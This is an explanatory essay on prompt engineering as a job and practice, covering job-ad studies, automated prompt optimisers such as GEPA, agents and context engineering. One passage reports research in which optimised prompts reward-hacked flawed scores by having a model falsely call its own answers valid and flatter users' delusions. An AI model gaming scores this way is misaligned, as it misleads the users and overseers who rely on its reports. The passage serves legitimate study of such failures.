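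Part of that job, according to the advertisement, is recognising which problems a prompt can solve and which require changes to the model itself. The employer would accept an exceptional prompt writer who is less comfortable with programming, but still requires basic Python, a common programming language.

Other employers want someone to fit prompts into existing systems. Mastek's *Senior Prompt Engineer*, an IT company's advertisement for a UK job, lists making outputs consistent and reducing delays among the duties. IT Jobs Watch's *Prompt Engineer* advertises a contract at £775 a day to design and evaluate prompts alongside policy staff on a British government AI programme. The job combines writing prompts for colleagues with building software.

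Some prompt engineers test what a model can do, or how it fails, without building a product. In 2023, Riley Goodside was the lead prompt engineer at Scale AI, which other AI developers could hire to look for weak spots in their models. Semafor's *what does an ai prompt engineer actually do* describes the company bombarding models with intricate prompts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, does related work when it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. If its researchers use a poor prompt, a model may fail a task it could have done, and they may judge it safer than it is. They therefore try to draw out the model's full abilities, which they call elicitation. The institute's checklist covers prompts and the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Researchers have to fix obvious failures, make sure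 the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report what didn't work so colleagues don't repeat it.

The AI Safety Institute needs programmers for this work as well as people who write prompts. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) listed pay of £65,000 to £135,000, almost half of it an allowance at both ends of the range.

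### Is it engineering?

Some people who do this work doubt that it is engineering. One developer in Liang and colleagues' study called it "a haphazard science of just adding a word". Others had followed AI companies' official advice and found it made no difference. Schulhoff and colleagues write that people cajole these systems rather than program them. Nobody could have calculated in advance that a second copy of an email would help, the way a civil engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold before anyone builds it.

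Trial and error is common in engineering. Engineers test wing shapes in wind tunnels and crash cars into walls because they can't predict everything from theory. They define what a good result is, measure it the same way each time and keep a record, so they can tell an improvement from a lucky attempt. A prompt engineer can do the same without understanding why a particular wording works. By this standard, a developer who tests each change on 200 complaints is doing engineering, unlike a clerk who keeps the first good draft.

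I find that reply only partly convincing when applied to the expert's 20 hours.

He measured everything and still followed a bad rule, because following it raised the score. A developer can measure whether a change improves the score, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether that improvement is worth having. Participants in De Martino and colleagues' workshop similarly thought that knowledge of prompting was often not enough without knowledge of the field and the organisation. Only six people took part in that discussion, but the entrapment case supports their view.

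Measurement also makes part of the job easier to automate. Once a team has a test set and a score, software can try hundreds of wordings more easily than a person can, as DSPy did with examples. A person still has to decide whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and notice if the test set contains no business accounts.

The test set also stays useful longer than the prompt. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but expect developers to keep testing them. If the energy company changes its model next year, the developer may have to discard the prompt's wording, but can still use the 200 complaints and their approved replies to check whether the new model gets the refunds right.

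## What do advertisements for prompt engineers ask for?

Anthropic and Mastek each described one job, which may not be typical. *Prompt Engineer: Analyzing Hard and Soft Skill Requirements in the AI Job Market* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2026) uses a wider sample of LinkedIn advertisements, collected on 7 April 2025 by searching for "prompt engineer" and four established titles: data scientist, data engineer, data analyst and machine learning engineer. Without duplicates, the sample contained 20,662 advertisements from more than 60 countries. Only 72 of them (0.35%) were for prompt engineers.

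The paper also counts 8,272 advertisements for data engineers, 6,782 for data analysts, 5,524 for data scientists and 1,958 for machine learning engineers. With the 72 for prompt engineers, these add up to 22,608, which is 1,946 more than the stated total. Perhaps some advertisements appeared in two searches and were counted under both titles. The larger total would make the prompt engineers' share 0.32%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result.

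The choice of titles matters more. The 0.35% is a share of the ads for five job titles the researchers chose, and it would be far smaller if they had added software developers or accountants. They also left out "AI engineer", a title that existed before ChatGPT. An energy company hiring someone to build its complaints tool could easily have advertised for an AI engineer, and the search would have missed the ad.

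LinkedIn is also more popular in some countries than in others. The sample has 514 advertisements from Singapore but only 152 from China and 109 from Japan, which can't reflect how many data jobs those countries have.

### From advertisement to list of skills

Because 20,000 advertisements were too many to read closely, Vu and Oppenlaender gave each one to a language model. They prompted it to list soft skills, such as teamwork, and hard skills, meaning technical abilities and specific knowledge, in phrases of one to four words. It listed qualifications separately.

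This produced thousands of differently worded phrases. To group them, the researchers used a program that turns phrases with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They then applied k-means clustering, a standard method that starts with k centres, assigns each phrase to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its phrases and repeats until little changes. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

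Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

Here x is a phrase's list of numbers and c(x) is the centre of its group. The method doesn't determine k, the number of groups, so Vu and Oppenlaender tried values from 5 to 20, looked at the results and settled on 8 groups of soft skills and 12 of hard skills. They named each group after reading its five most common phrases.

The table shows the main groups. Each figure is a percentage of all the hard skills or all the soft skills mentioned.

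| Group | Prompt engineers | Other four roles |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard skills** | | |
| Machine learning and AI | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| Prompt design | 18.7% | 3.6% |
| Data science and AI tools | 17.8% | 25.1% |
| Connecting and deploying software | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Python and scripting | 9.2% | 7.1% |
| Storing and modelling data | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| SQL and databases | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| **Soft skills** | | |
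| Teamwork | 21.9% | 19.7% |
| Communication | 21.9% | 19.6% |
| Adaptability and critical thinking | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| Problem-solving | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| Time and project management | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Some of these names differ from the paper's. The prompt design group is labelled "Agile & Testing" in the paper's tables, agile being a way of organising software projects. The group's most common phrase by far in the advertisements for prompt engineers was "prompt engineering", with 47 mentions. "A/B testing", which means comparing two versions of something on real users, had three.

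The odd label probably arose because other roles supplied more than 99% of the advertisements. Their vocabulary largely determined the groups, so "prompt engineering" was grouped with "agile methodologies". Vu and Oppenlaender have cited the 18.7% both as a sign that prompt engineers need more testing skills than other workers and as a figure for prompting methods. The phrases support only the second reading. The developers interviewed by Liang and colleagues described testing as a large part of the job, but the 18.7% is not evidence for that.

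Other groups are also mixed. The paper's "Big Data Processing" group includes TypeScript, a language for building web applications, and "analytical skills" is the most common phrase under "Leadership & Independence". Vu and Oppenlaender acknowledge that their grouping contains errors because it ignores the context of phrases.

The extraction prompt may have influenced the results too. It gave communication, teamwork, Python and prompt engineering as examples of skills, and all four featured prominently in the findings. Employers often ask for these skills anyway, but including "teamwork" in the prompt may have made the model more likely to report it when an advertisement mentioned "a friendly group of colleagues". Running the same advertisements through a prompt with different examples would show how much the choice of examples matters.

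### Percentages of different things

Of the percentages listed in the paper's summary, those for AI knowledge (22.8%) and prompt design (18.7%) are shares of hard skills, while those for communication (21.9%) and creative problem-solving (15.8%) are shares of soft skills. The four figures therefore don't form a single ranking with communication ahead of prompt design.

Suppose an advertisement names ten hard skills, including Python, and two soft skills, including communication. Python makes up 10% of the hard skills and communication 50% of the soft ones, although the employer mentioned each once.

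The paper lists every phrase in its smallest groups, so the totals can be estimated from those groups' percentages. The 72 advertisements contained a little over 300 mentions of soft skills and between 690 and 860 of hard skills. Communication made up 21.9% of the soft-skill mentions, or about 70, and prompt design made up 18.7% of the hard-skill mentions, or about 130 to 160. Phrases about prompting were therefore roughly twice as common as phrases about communication.

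The small numbers also weaken the comparisons between roles. With about 310 mentions, a share of one fifth has a standard error of more than two percentage points. The 2.3-point gap in communication between prompt engineers and the other roles could therefore easily be due to chance, as could the gap in teamwork.

A simpler measure is the number of advertisements that mention a particular phrase. The figures below assume that the model listed each phrase at most once per advertisement.

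| Phrase | Per 100 advertisements, prompt engineers | Per 100 advertisements, other four roles |
|---|---|---|
| prompt engineering | 65 | 1.4 |
| Python | 46 | 61 |
| collaboration | 38 | 36 |
| natural language processing | 22 | 4 |
| communication | 21 | 39 |
| machine learning | 13 | 21 |
| creativity | 10 | 4 |
| SQL | 6 | 55 |

Only four of the 72 advertisements for prompt engineers asked for SQL, the standard language for querying databases, compared with more than half of the other advertisements. Those for prompt engineers were much more likely to ask for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

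Advertisements for prompt engineers seem to ask for much the same personal qualities as other advertisements. The word "communication" on its own was less common in them, though employers sometimes wrote "communication skills" or "strong written communication" instead. The five most common phrases in each communication group add up to 50 mentions per 100 advertisements for prompt engineers and 59 per 100 for the others. Rarer wordings could change that comparison, but the advertisements give little evidence that prompt engineers need to be unusually good communicators.

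Vu and Oppenlaender report statistically significant differences in skills between roles, but each test compared all five roles at once. The sample included thousands of data engineers and data analysts, so a difference between those two roles would make the result significant even if prompt engineers resembled everyone else. The gaps are large enough to show that the technical profile is distinctive, and the tests add little to that evidence. Some of the distinctiveness was inevitable, because employers advertising for a prompt engineer will usually mention prompts.

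"Python" appeared in 33 of the 72 advertisements. "Python programming" and "Python development" appeared ten times between them, so as many as 43 advertisements (60%) could have mentioned Python, not counting rarer wordings. These counts bear on a popular claim from 2023 that people who could write well but couldn't program would be able to get these jobs. Someone who didn't know Python could still have applied for a good number of them, though some may have required another programming language.

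### Which skills go together?

The researchers also looked for pairs of skills that appeared together unusually often. For each soft skill and hard skill, they compared the observed number of pairings, O, with the number E that would occur if the two were unrelated:

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of all pairings that involve the soft skill, and p₂ is the share that involve the hard skill. If the two skills are unrelated, r falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 4.6% of the time, so Vu and Oppenlaender treated values outside that range as significant.

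They found six associations between skills. For example, attention to detail tended to appear with databases (2.51), and teamwork with connecting and deploying software (2.22). Stakeholder management and business sense tended not to appear with machine learning (−2.53). They suggest this might mean the job has separate technical and business versions.

But 8 soft groups and 12 hard groups make 96 pairs. Even if no skills were related, about 4.6% of those pairs, or four or five, would pass the threshold by chance, and six or more would pass over a quarter of the time. Even a value as extreme as −2.53 should turn up about once in 96 pairs. The formula is also unreliable for rare skills, and both attention to detail and databases were rare in these advertisements. Technical and business versions of the job may well exist, as Anthropic's and Mastek's advertisements suggest, but these pairings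 are weak evidence for them.

### A profession or a skill?

In the first version of their paper, released in May 2025, Vu and Oppenlaender concluded that prompt engineering "is becoming its own profession". In the November 2026 version, they concluded that it is better understood as a skill useful in many professions. Both versions use the same 72 advertisements and report the same percentages. The study's website, *The Prompt Engineer*, still calls the job "a new species".

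They argue for the later view on the grounds that the skills are distinctive but few employers advertise the job. A lack of advertisements isn't enough on its own to show that prompt engineering isn't a profession, since piloting ships is a profession and few employers advertise for harbour pilots.

Better evidence comes from the advertisements for other roles, which contained 285 mentions of "prompt engineering", about 86% of the total. Those for prompt engineers contained 47. This fits the idea that prompt engineering is a skill people use within an existing occupation. The true imbalance is probably greater, because the search left out AI engineers and every occupation outside data and AI.

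Employers rarely asked for the skill in other roles. The 285 mentions amount to about one in every 70 advertisements for those roles, all of which are technical jobs where one might expect to see it. Fortune (2025) reported in spring 2025 that generative AI terms of any kind appeared in about three in every 1,000 advertisements across all occupations on the job site Indeed. The sample can't establish that prompting is useful in "many professions", because it includes no advertisements for nurses, lawyers or complaints clerks.

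In the revised paper, Vu and Oppenlaender also argue that conditions favoured the job title "prompt engineer" in April 2025, because people were by then using language models every day but companies had not yet widely adopted agents. If the title was rare even then, they argue, it was never likely to become common. They leave open whether its share has fallen since.

However, April 2025 may have been too early to judge, because companies often give a new kind of work to existing staff before creating a separate job for it, a delay that Vu and Oppenlaender themselves have described. Agents also need carefully written instructions. A single day's count can't distinguish a job that is slowly growing from one that peaked in 2023. The argument from timing would be weaker if a later search with the same titles and countries found that prompt engineers made up a clearly larger share. The conclusion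 would also be weaker if people began to train for the job and stay in it for years.

### Other advertisements and freelance contracts

Kutela and colleagues explored the work, qualifications and pay of prompt engineers in a 2023 paper on AI and job creation. Vu and Oppenlaender, writing later, did not analyse pay.

In KDnuggets' *Prompt Engineering*, Mahdi Ahmadi, who teaches data analytics at the University of North Texas, describes 73 advertisements he collected from popular job sites. He was struck by how few he could find. Among those that stated a salary, the average range was $90,000 to $195,000 a year, but individual figures ran from $30,000 to $500,000. Such a wide range suggests employers were using the title for very different jobs. Some of the advertisements had other titles, including "AI Engineer" and "IT Innovation Analyst".

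Ahmadi describes a more technical job than Vu and Oppenlaender do. He lists two to five years of Python among the essential qualifications, and says that employers commonly required a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field. He used ChatGPT and Claude to summarise all the advertisements together, then checked the results by hand. Such a summary describes a typical advertisement, so it can make a common requirement look universal. Vu and Oppenlaender's counts suggest that people who don't program could qualify for more of the jobs. The two collections of advertisements are nearly the same size, and both are too small to show whether the job changed in the time between them.

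Larger studies usually search advertisements for fixed keywords. Popa, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce. A job postings-driven analysis*, searched 157,552 English-language advertisements from 2018 to 2025 for terms that included "prompt engineering". They found that mentions of AI skills rose sharply after 2021.

A keyword search applies the same rule to every advertisement, and anyone can repeat it. But it misses advertisements that describe the skill in other words, such as "able to give clear instructions to a language model", which a model extracting skills might catch. It also counts advertisements in which a company promotes its own prompt engineering without asking applicants for the skill.

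The larger problem with Popa and colleagues' sample is that it mixes different kinds of jobs. It combines 12 public datasets with advertisements from ReliefWeb, a site for humanitarian jobs. One dataset covers general American vacancies from 2019, another covers European healthcare jobs, and several contain only AI and data jobs. If the AI and data advertisements come mostly from the later years, mentions of AI skills would rise even if no employer had changed what it asked for. Vu and Oppenlaender's sample comes from one site on one day, so it avoids this problem but can't show a trend.

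Freelance marketplaces also record what happens after a job is advertised. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) studied jobs posted on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. They used a language model to identify AI-related jobs, meaning those that asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output.

Building chatbots and machine learning models was the largest category of tasks in these jobs, though its share fell from 21.8% in 2023 to 17.8% in 2025. Clients increasingly wanted videos, social media campaigns, automated marketing and AI features in their own applications. Most of the tasks that gained share describe a finished product or a business function. Upwork's list of eight AI specialisations includes chatbot development, video generation and data labelling, but not prompt engineering.

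Building a chatbot includes writing its prompts, so prompt writing presumably continues as part of these larger projects. The missing category reflects how Upwork sorts jobs, and some clients may still ask specifically for prompts.

The contracts also suggest that clients bought bigger projects rather than paid a premium for an hour of AI expertise. AI-related jobs offered hourly rates only about 1.5% higher than other jobs of the same type posted in the same month, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if businesses believe that AI creates work for freelancers, but they do not claim that AI caused the differences. Clients with bigger budgets may simply be more likely to want AI.

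### What happens after someone is hired

Employers write advertisements to attract applicants, often before they know exactly what the job will involve. "Collaboration" appeared in more than a third of the advertisements both for prompt engineers and for the other roles. The word is easy to add, and hardly any employer would say that teamwork doesn't matter. Employers may also leave out skills they take for granted, so a job may require skills that its advertisement doesn't mention.

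Advertisements also can't show who got the job. An employer might ask for Python, natural language processing and experience with three software tools, then hire a good writer who has none of them. Vu and Oppenlaender propose interviewing prompt engineers and their employers about the daily work. Those interviews would help establish which advertised skills people use.

Workers may frequently use a skill that doesn't improve their results. The expert who wrote the entrapment prompt would have met most of the requirements in these advertisements, but he still followed a mistaken rule. To find out which skills matter, an employer could have people with different strengths write prompts using the same 200 complaints, then compare how often the prompts fail on letters the writers haven't seen.

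## Can software write the prompts instead?

The energy company could also give its 200 complaints to a program that writes the prompt. In automated prompt optimisation, software proposes, tests and selects prompts without a person writing each one. The automatic rewriting in the image experiment was cruder because GPT-4 changed people's prompts without checking whether the pictures improved.

The software needs a task, a test set and a way to score outputs. A language model proposes prompts, the software runs each one on the test set and scores the outputs, and the best prompts become the starting point for the next round.

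Early prompt-writing software mostly generated candidate prompts and sorted them, according to *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). With APE (2022), a model suggested many instructions and the program kept whichever scored best. OPRO (2023) added the earlier attempts and their scores to the request, so the model could try to beat them. DSPy (2023), which did better than the human expert at detecting entrapment, can choose instructions and worked examples together.

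A score alone gives the model little to learn from. A score of 60% shows that four in ten answers were wrong, but not what was wrong with them. Newer methods let the model read the incorrect answers.

### Learning from the mistakes

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the method that most later work uses for comparison. It starts with a simple prompt and splits the examples into a practice set and a selection set. It then repeats these steps:

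1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a few practice examples.
3. Show a language model the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any comments on what went wrong, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples, and discard it if it does no better.
5. Otherwise, run it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

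When the program has used all its allotted runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set. The comments in step 3 can come from software, such as the error message from a failed program, or from people. A clerk gives the model more information by explaining why a reply was wrong than by only marking it wrong.

In step 1, always picking the best prompt so far tends to get the search stuck refining one approach. GEPA instead finds which prompts did best on each selection example. It drops a prompt if another scores at least as high on every example and higher on at least one, then picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples. On four tasks with a small open model, this raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 when the program always picked the best prompt.

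### Two rounds on customer emails

Suppose the company wants to sort emails into "billing", "moving home" and "emergency", and a clerk has already sorted 40 of them. The program uses 20 for practice and 20 for selection. The starting prompt just names the three categories.

In the first round, the program tries this prompt on four practice emails, and the model wrongly files two of them under billing. In one, a customer who is moving out on Friday asks where to send a final meter reading. In the other, a customer smells gas and also has a question about a bill. After processing these mistakes, the rewriting model adds to the prompt that any sign of danger means "emergency", whatever else the email contains, and that final readings belong under "moving home".

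The second round starts from the improved prompt and uses four different emails. The model makes only one mistake, filing an email under moving home when the customer moved last March and is disputing an old bill. The new rule is to use that category only if the customer has not moved yet. This rule corrects the mistake but causes new ones in the selection set, where some customers report a move after it has happened.

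| Prompt | Practice emails, before and after the change | Selection emails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | – | 14 of 20 |
| After round 1 | 2 of 4, then 4 of 4 | 17 of 20 |
| After round 2 | 3 of 4, then 4 of 4 | 16 of 20 |

Suppose the round 2 prompt has a lower total but correctly sorts one selection email that both earlier prompts got wrong. GEPA then keeps it. If the round 1 prompt also correctly sorts every email that the starting prompt did, GEPA drops the starting prompt and picks between the other two with almost equal chances. A third round might combine their strengths. If the search stopped after round 2, it would return the round 1 prompt, which the company should still test on emails outside the 40.

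### How much better are the prompts, and what do they cost?

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. The table compares its scores on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with those of MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser.

| Task | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
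| Checking claims against sources | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Delegating requests without leaking private details | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| Other mathematics | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The largest gain came where the starting prompt was weakest. For one part of the document task, that prompt was a single line with the names of the inputs and an instruction to write a search query. GEPA's version included an instruction to use a second search to look for what the first one missed. A competent person could have written that, so a company with a decent prompt would probably gain less than the table shows.

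Comparisons with handwritten prompts are fairer. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a handwritten prompt for checking another model's work from 91.0% to 92.5% on one measure and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another, but the new prompt was four and a half times as long. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a larger advantage on mathematics problems. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a handwritten prompt added two points, which could be chance. Some of GEPA's gain came from better formatting, because its prompt included instructions to write only the final answer, in the format that the marking software expected. The answers also arrived 30% faster.

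GEPA can also fail. *p1* (2026) found that it barely improved on the original model on a mixed set of reasoning problems, and that the prompt it produced contained memorised examples instead of general rules.

Researchers usually measure how much work this takes by counting runs, where a run is one attempt at one example. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged about 3,900 runs per task. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, used 24,000 and reached a lower average score, though it did better on competition mathematics. Most of GEPA's runs went on selection, so later versions try to use fewer runs for that step. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cut full selection tests from 30 to 20, and *AdaGEPA* (2026) beat the original on a dialogue task with half the runs.

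Singh and colleagues removed the loop. They gave a coding agent a file of past attempts at a task, told it to write a better prompt, and let it choose the method. The agent wrote programs to count the failures, then read the attempts that looked most informative. It found, for instance, that 123 of another agent's 284 calls to one tool were exact duplicates. Producing a prompt this way cost about $1.60, while a search that retests every candidate cost more than 22 times as much.

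| Task | Original prompt | Coding agent | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores | 56.7% | 83.3% | 74.0% |
| Retail customer service | 32.5% | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| Telecom customer service | 19.2% | 39.2% | 17.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% |

These results overstate the coding agent's advantage a little. GEPA had only 120 runs per task, while Agrawal and colleagues gave it at least 1,800. Each test used only 40 or 50 tasks, and when the rival methods got extra data, the coding agent led on two of the four tests. Still, at $1.60, the energy company could afford to try the method whenever its supplier updates the model, provided it keeps records of past letters and their outcomes. The customer service scores also show the limits of prompting, since at least three in five tasks still failed.

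### The wrong score

People still have to supply the aim, the examples and the scoring rule. In the email illustration, the scoring rule treated all mistakes alike. If one test email in 20 is an emergency, a prompt that sends every report of a gas leak to billing can still score 95%.

A flawed score matters more when software optimizes prompts to raise it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the model had to build a chain of words where each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, then list reasons why its own pairs might be invalid. Another model graded the whole response. An honest list of weaknesses lowered the grade, so prompts scored higher when they told the model to claim that every pair was valid. In another task, the score rewarded the model for agreeing with users'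 delusions, but only if the users were trusting.

GEPA raised the flawed scores and generally made the model worse at what the researchers wanted. But the prompts it wrote described the tricks in plain English, whereas reinforcement learning would bury them in the model's billions of parameters. When a second model deleted the tricks from the prompts, the bad behaviour decreased and some of the real improvement remained.

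Most of these runs told the software to look for ways to exploit the score, so they don't show how often it would happen by accident. The model that cleaned up the prompts also had information about which trick to remove, while a manager reading an optimised prompt may not know what to look for. For example, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA looked for prompts that made answers worse. It found one that mixed a few facts about honey, dolphins and the Nile into an ordinary request. A reader would probably find that prompt odd but harmless, yet it cut a model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

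A score can also leave out something the company wants. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made a small model better at noughts and crosses, but the number of different games the model played in 200 matches fell from 96 to 6. Losing that variety hardly matters if the aim is to win, but it would matter to a marketing team that scored slogans by clicks and got the same slogan every time.

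Suppose the energy company scores its letters by how few customers write back. The software might then choose a prompt that produces letters calling the decision "final", because those get the fewest replies, even from customers who are still owed money. Reading the prompt might reveal this, but the company should also have a clerk check a sample of letters against the payment records, because the software has not optimized the prompt to pass that check.

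### When an agent writes the prompts

Agents write prompts without anyone setting out to optimise them. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to find every customer charged twice in October and prepare refunds and letters. The agent makes a plan, searches the payment records, looks up the policy and writes an instruction for each letter, perhaps passing it to another model. The supervisor receives a folder of letters and a list of payments, but doesn't see the instructions unless they open the log.

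Vishnyakova (2026) explains in *Context Engineering* that the language model inside an agent can only write a request to look up an account. The surrounding program looks it up, stores the result, selects what the model receives next and applies rules about what the model may do.

The supervisor's request therefore differs from the clerk's prompt. The supervisor writes little about tone or wording but has to define a double charge, since two identical payments on one day might be for two properties, and state whether the agent may send the letters or only draft them. The clerk could leave such points vague and correct the first draft, but an agent with too much freedom may have refunded 300 people before the supervisor sees a result.

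### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026 for tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

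Twenty-seven hours is three or four working days. By the break-even formula, a model that succeeds half the time on a task that long saves time if describing the task and checking the result together take less than 13.5 hours.

A 50% success rate is far too low for some work, though. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

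2^(−t/27),

which gives 80% for a task of about nine hours and 99% for one of only 23 minutes. Real agents may not follow this curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because, as its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, that would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

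Agents do less well on work that software can't grade. According to METR's page, their performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from inside AI companies are lower too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI at an 80% success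 rate.

Naam's comparison relies on estimates of what METR would have measured, and real work may include tasks that nobody could have completed. But METR's tasks include all the information needed to solve them, while real requests often depend on facts that nobody wrote down. The energy company should expect results closer to OpenAI's 46% than to METR's figure, at least until someone tells the agent about the customers with two properties.

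### Is context engineering new?

Giving an agent such facts is part of context engineering, which means deciding what information, tools and instructions a model sees while it works. *Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) traces the term's popularity to June 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the core skill in serious applications of language models. In September 2025, Anthropic described it as curating and maintaining the information available to an agent as it runs.

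Some of this is a new name for an old practice. In Calboreanu's opening example, a worker asks for a project status report and gets a generic template. The worker asks again, this time including the project plan, last month's report and a note about the reader, and gets a much better draft. The clerk who attached the payment record and refund policy did the same thing, and most people would have called that a good prompt.

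Calboreanu's evidence also concerns this older practice. He recorded 200 of his own exchanges with AI tools in which he assembled the material systematically. He accepted the first result in 55% of them, compared with 32% of 50 earlier exchanges, and the average number of attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.0. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But he chose the tasks, judged the results and had more practice by the end, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the method.

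The newer part is managing the information a model is given over a long task. The clerk chooses what goes into each prompt, but an agent working through 50 steps accumulates search results, error messages and abandoned plans. Vishnyakova points out that the trouble may lie in the information the model is given at step 47, which rewording the original request cannot fix. The model that overlooked planted errors while reading a large batch of documents had a similar problem.

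She proposes five tests for the material a model is given at each step: relevance, sufficiency, isolation, economy and provenance. In the refund task, the model writing Mrs Khan's letter needs her payment record and the policy, and both should come from the company's systems. It should not receive the other 299 customers' records, which cost money to process and might end up in her letter. Programmers have to build most of this, but a supervisor can help by saying which version of the policy is current.

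Vishnyakova adds two more layers, "intent engineering" for a company's goals and trade-offs and "specification engineering" for its policies and standards in a form that agents can use. She bases them on company documentation, surveys and her own experience of building agents, not on tests of whether they improve results. Managers have always had to write down goals and policies, but agents need more complete instructions because they may repeatedly follow an outdated policy that an experienced clerk would know to ignore.

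### What the worker still has to decide

The supervisor first has to say what result counts as finished and what the agent must not do to reach it. "Refund everyone we overcharged" could mean October's double payments or every billing error since 2019. A useful request specifies the period, how to treat doubtful cases and a result that someone can check, such as a list whose total matches the bank's records.

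The supervisor may also need to divide a large task. An agent can do the whole search for double charges, because the answer can be checked. The supervisor might keep the cases where the company wrongly cut off a customer's electricity, because deciding how much to offer takes judgment.

Deciding what an agent can access is separate from writing its prompt, because a model may not follow a limit set in the prompt. Models tend to miss a few of the requirements in a long prompt, and one of those could be a rule against refunds above £200. If the payment system blocks the agent from issuing larger refunds, missing that rule does no harm.

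Checkpoints limit how much work a mistake can spoil. On the simple curve above, an agent succeeds at a 27-hour task half the time, so it needs two attempts on average if the supervisor looks only at the end. If the task is split into three nine-hour stages with a check after each, every stage succeeds 79% of the time and needs about 1.26 attempts on average, so the agent does about 37% less work. The supervisor's reading falls by the same proportion if each stage takes a third as long to check as the whole task. This assumes the supervisor notices every mistake, which is unlikely. A checkpoint is most useful just before a step that is hard to undo, such as sending money.

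### Prompting on a larger scale, or management?

Vishnyakova thinks prompting remains the foundation of this work. In her scheme, each new layer includes the ones below it, and she calls it a mistake to declare prompt engineering dead. The supervisor still writes instructions in ordinary language, and many of the failures are familiar, such as an unstated exception or an ambiguous term.

De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, describes software engineering as becoming more like management, with engineers spending less time writing code and more time specifying what they want, supervising agents and validating the agents' work. He drew on research papers and on talks, interviews and posts by prominent people in AI. Many of these people build or sell the tools, so their statements are better evidence of what the industry expects than of how engineers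 spend their days.

The comparison with management fits delegation and access well, but it fits less well elsewhere. A supervisor can run an agent ten times on the same task, read a log of every step and throw away nine of the results, which no manager could do with staff. A good employee also learns the company's habits after a few corrections, while an agent may need them in writing each time. Testing people is a better way than analogy to find out whether good managers also direct agents well.

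Software may take over these tasks too. Agents already divide work into steps, and the coding agent in Singh and colleagues' experiment chose its own method of analysis. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

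Planning and checkpoints seem the easiest to automate, because the company can score a plan by whether it worked. An agent could also propose a definition of a double charge and ask the supervisor to approve it. People will probably keep deciding who gets access for longer, even if agents become good at it, because the company is responsible for the refunds.

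## What became of the prompt engineer as a job?

Someone has to define an agent's task and decide what it can access, but few companies employ a prompt engineer to do this. In 2023, many forecasters and journalists expected companies to employ prompt engineers for this work.

### The hottest new job of 2023

In February 2023, the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "Tech's hottest new job: AI whisperer. No coding required." In *Tech's hottest new job*, Willison (2023) repeated the defence of prompt engineers he had given the paper. He was answering people who thought prompt engineers were paid for typing things into a box, and he pointed out that the models give careless users false and misleading answers.

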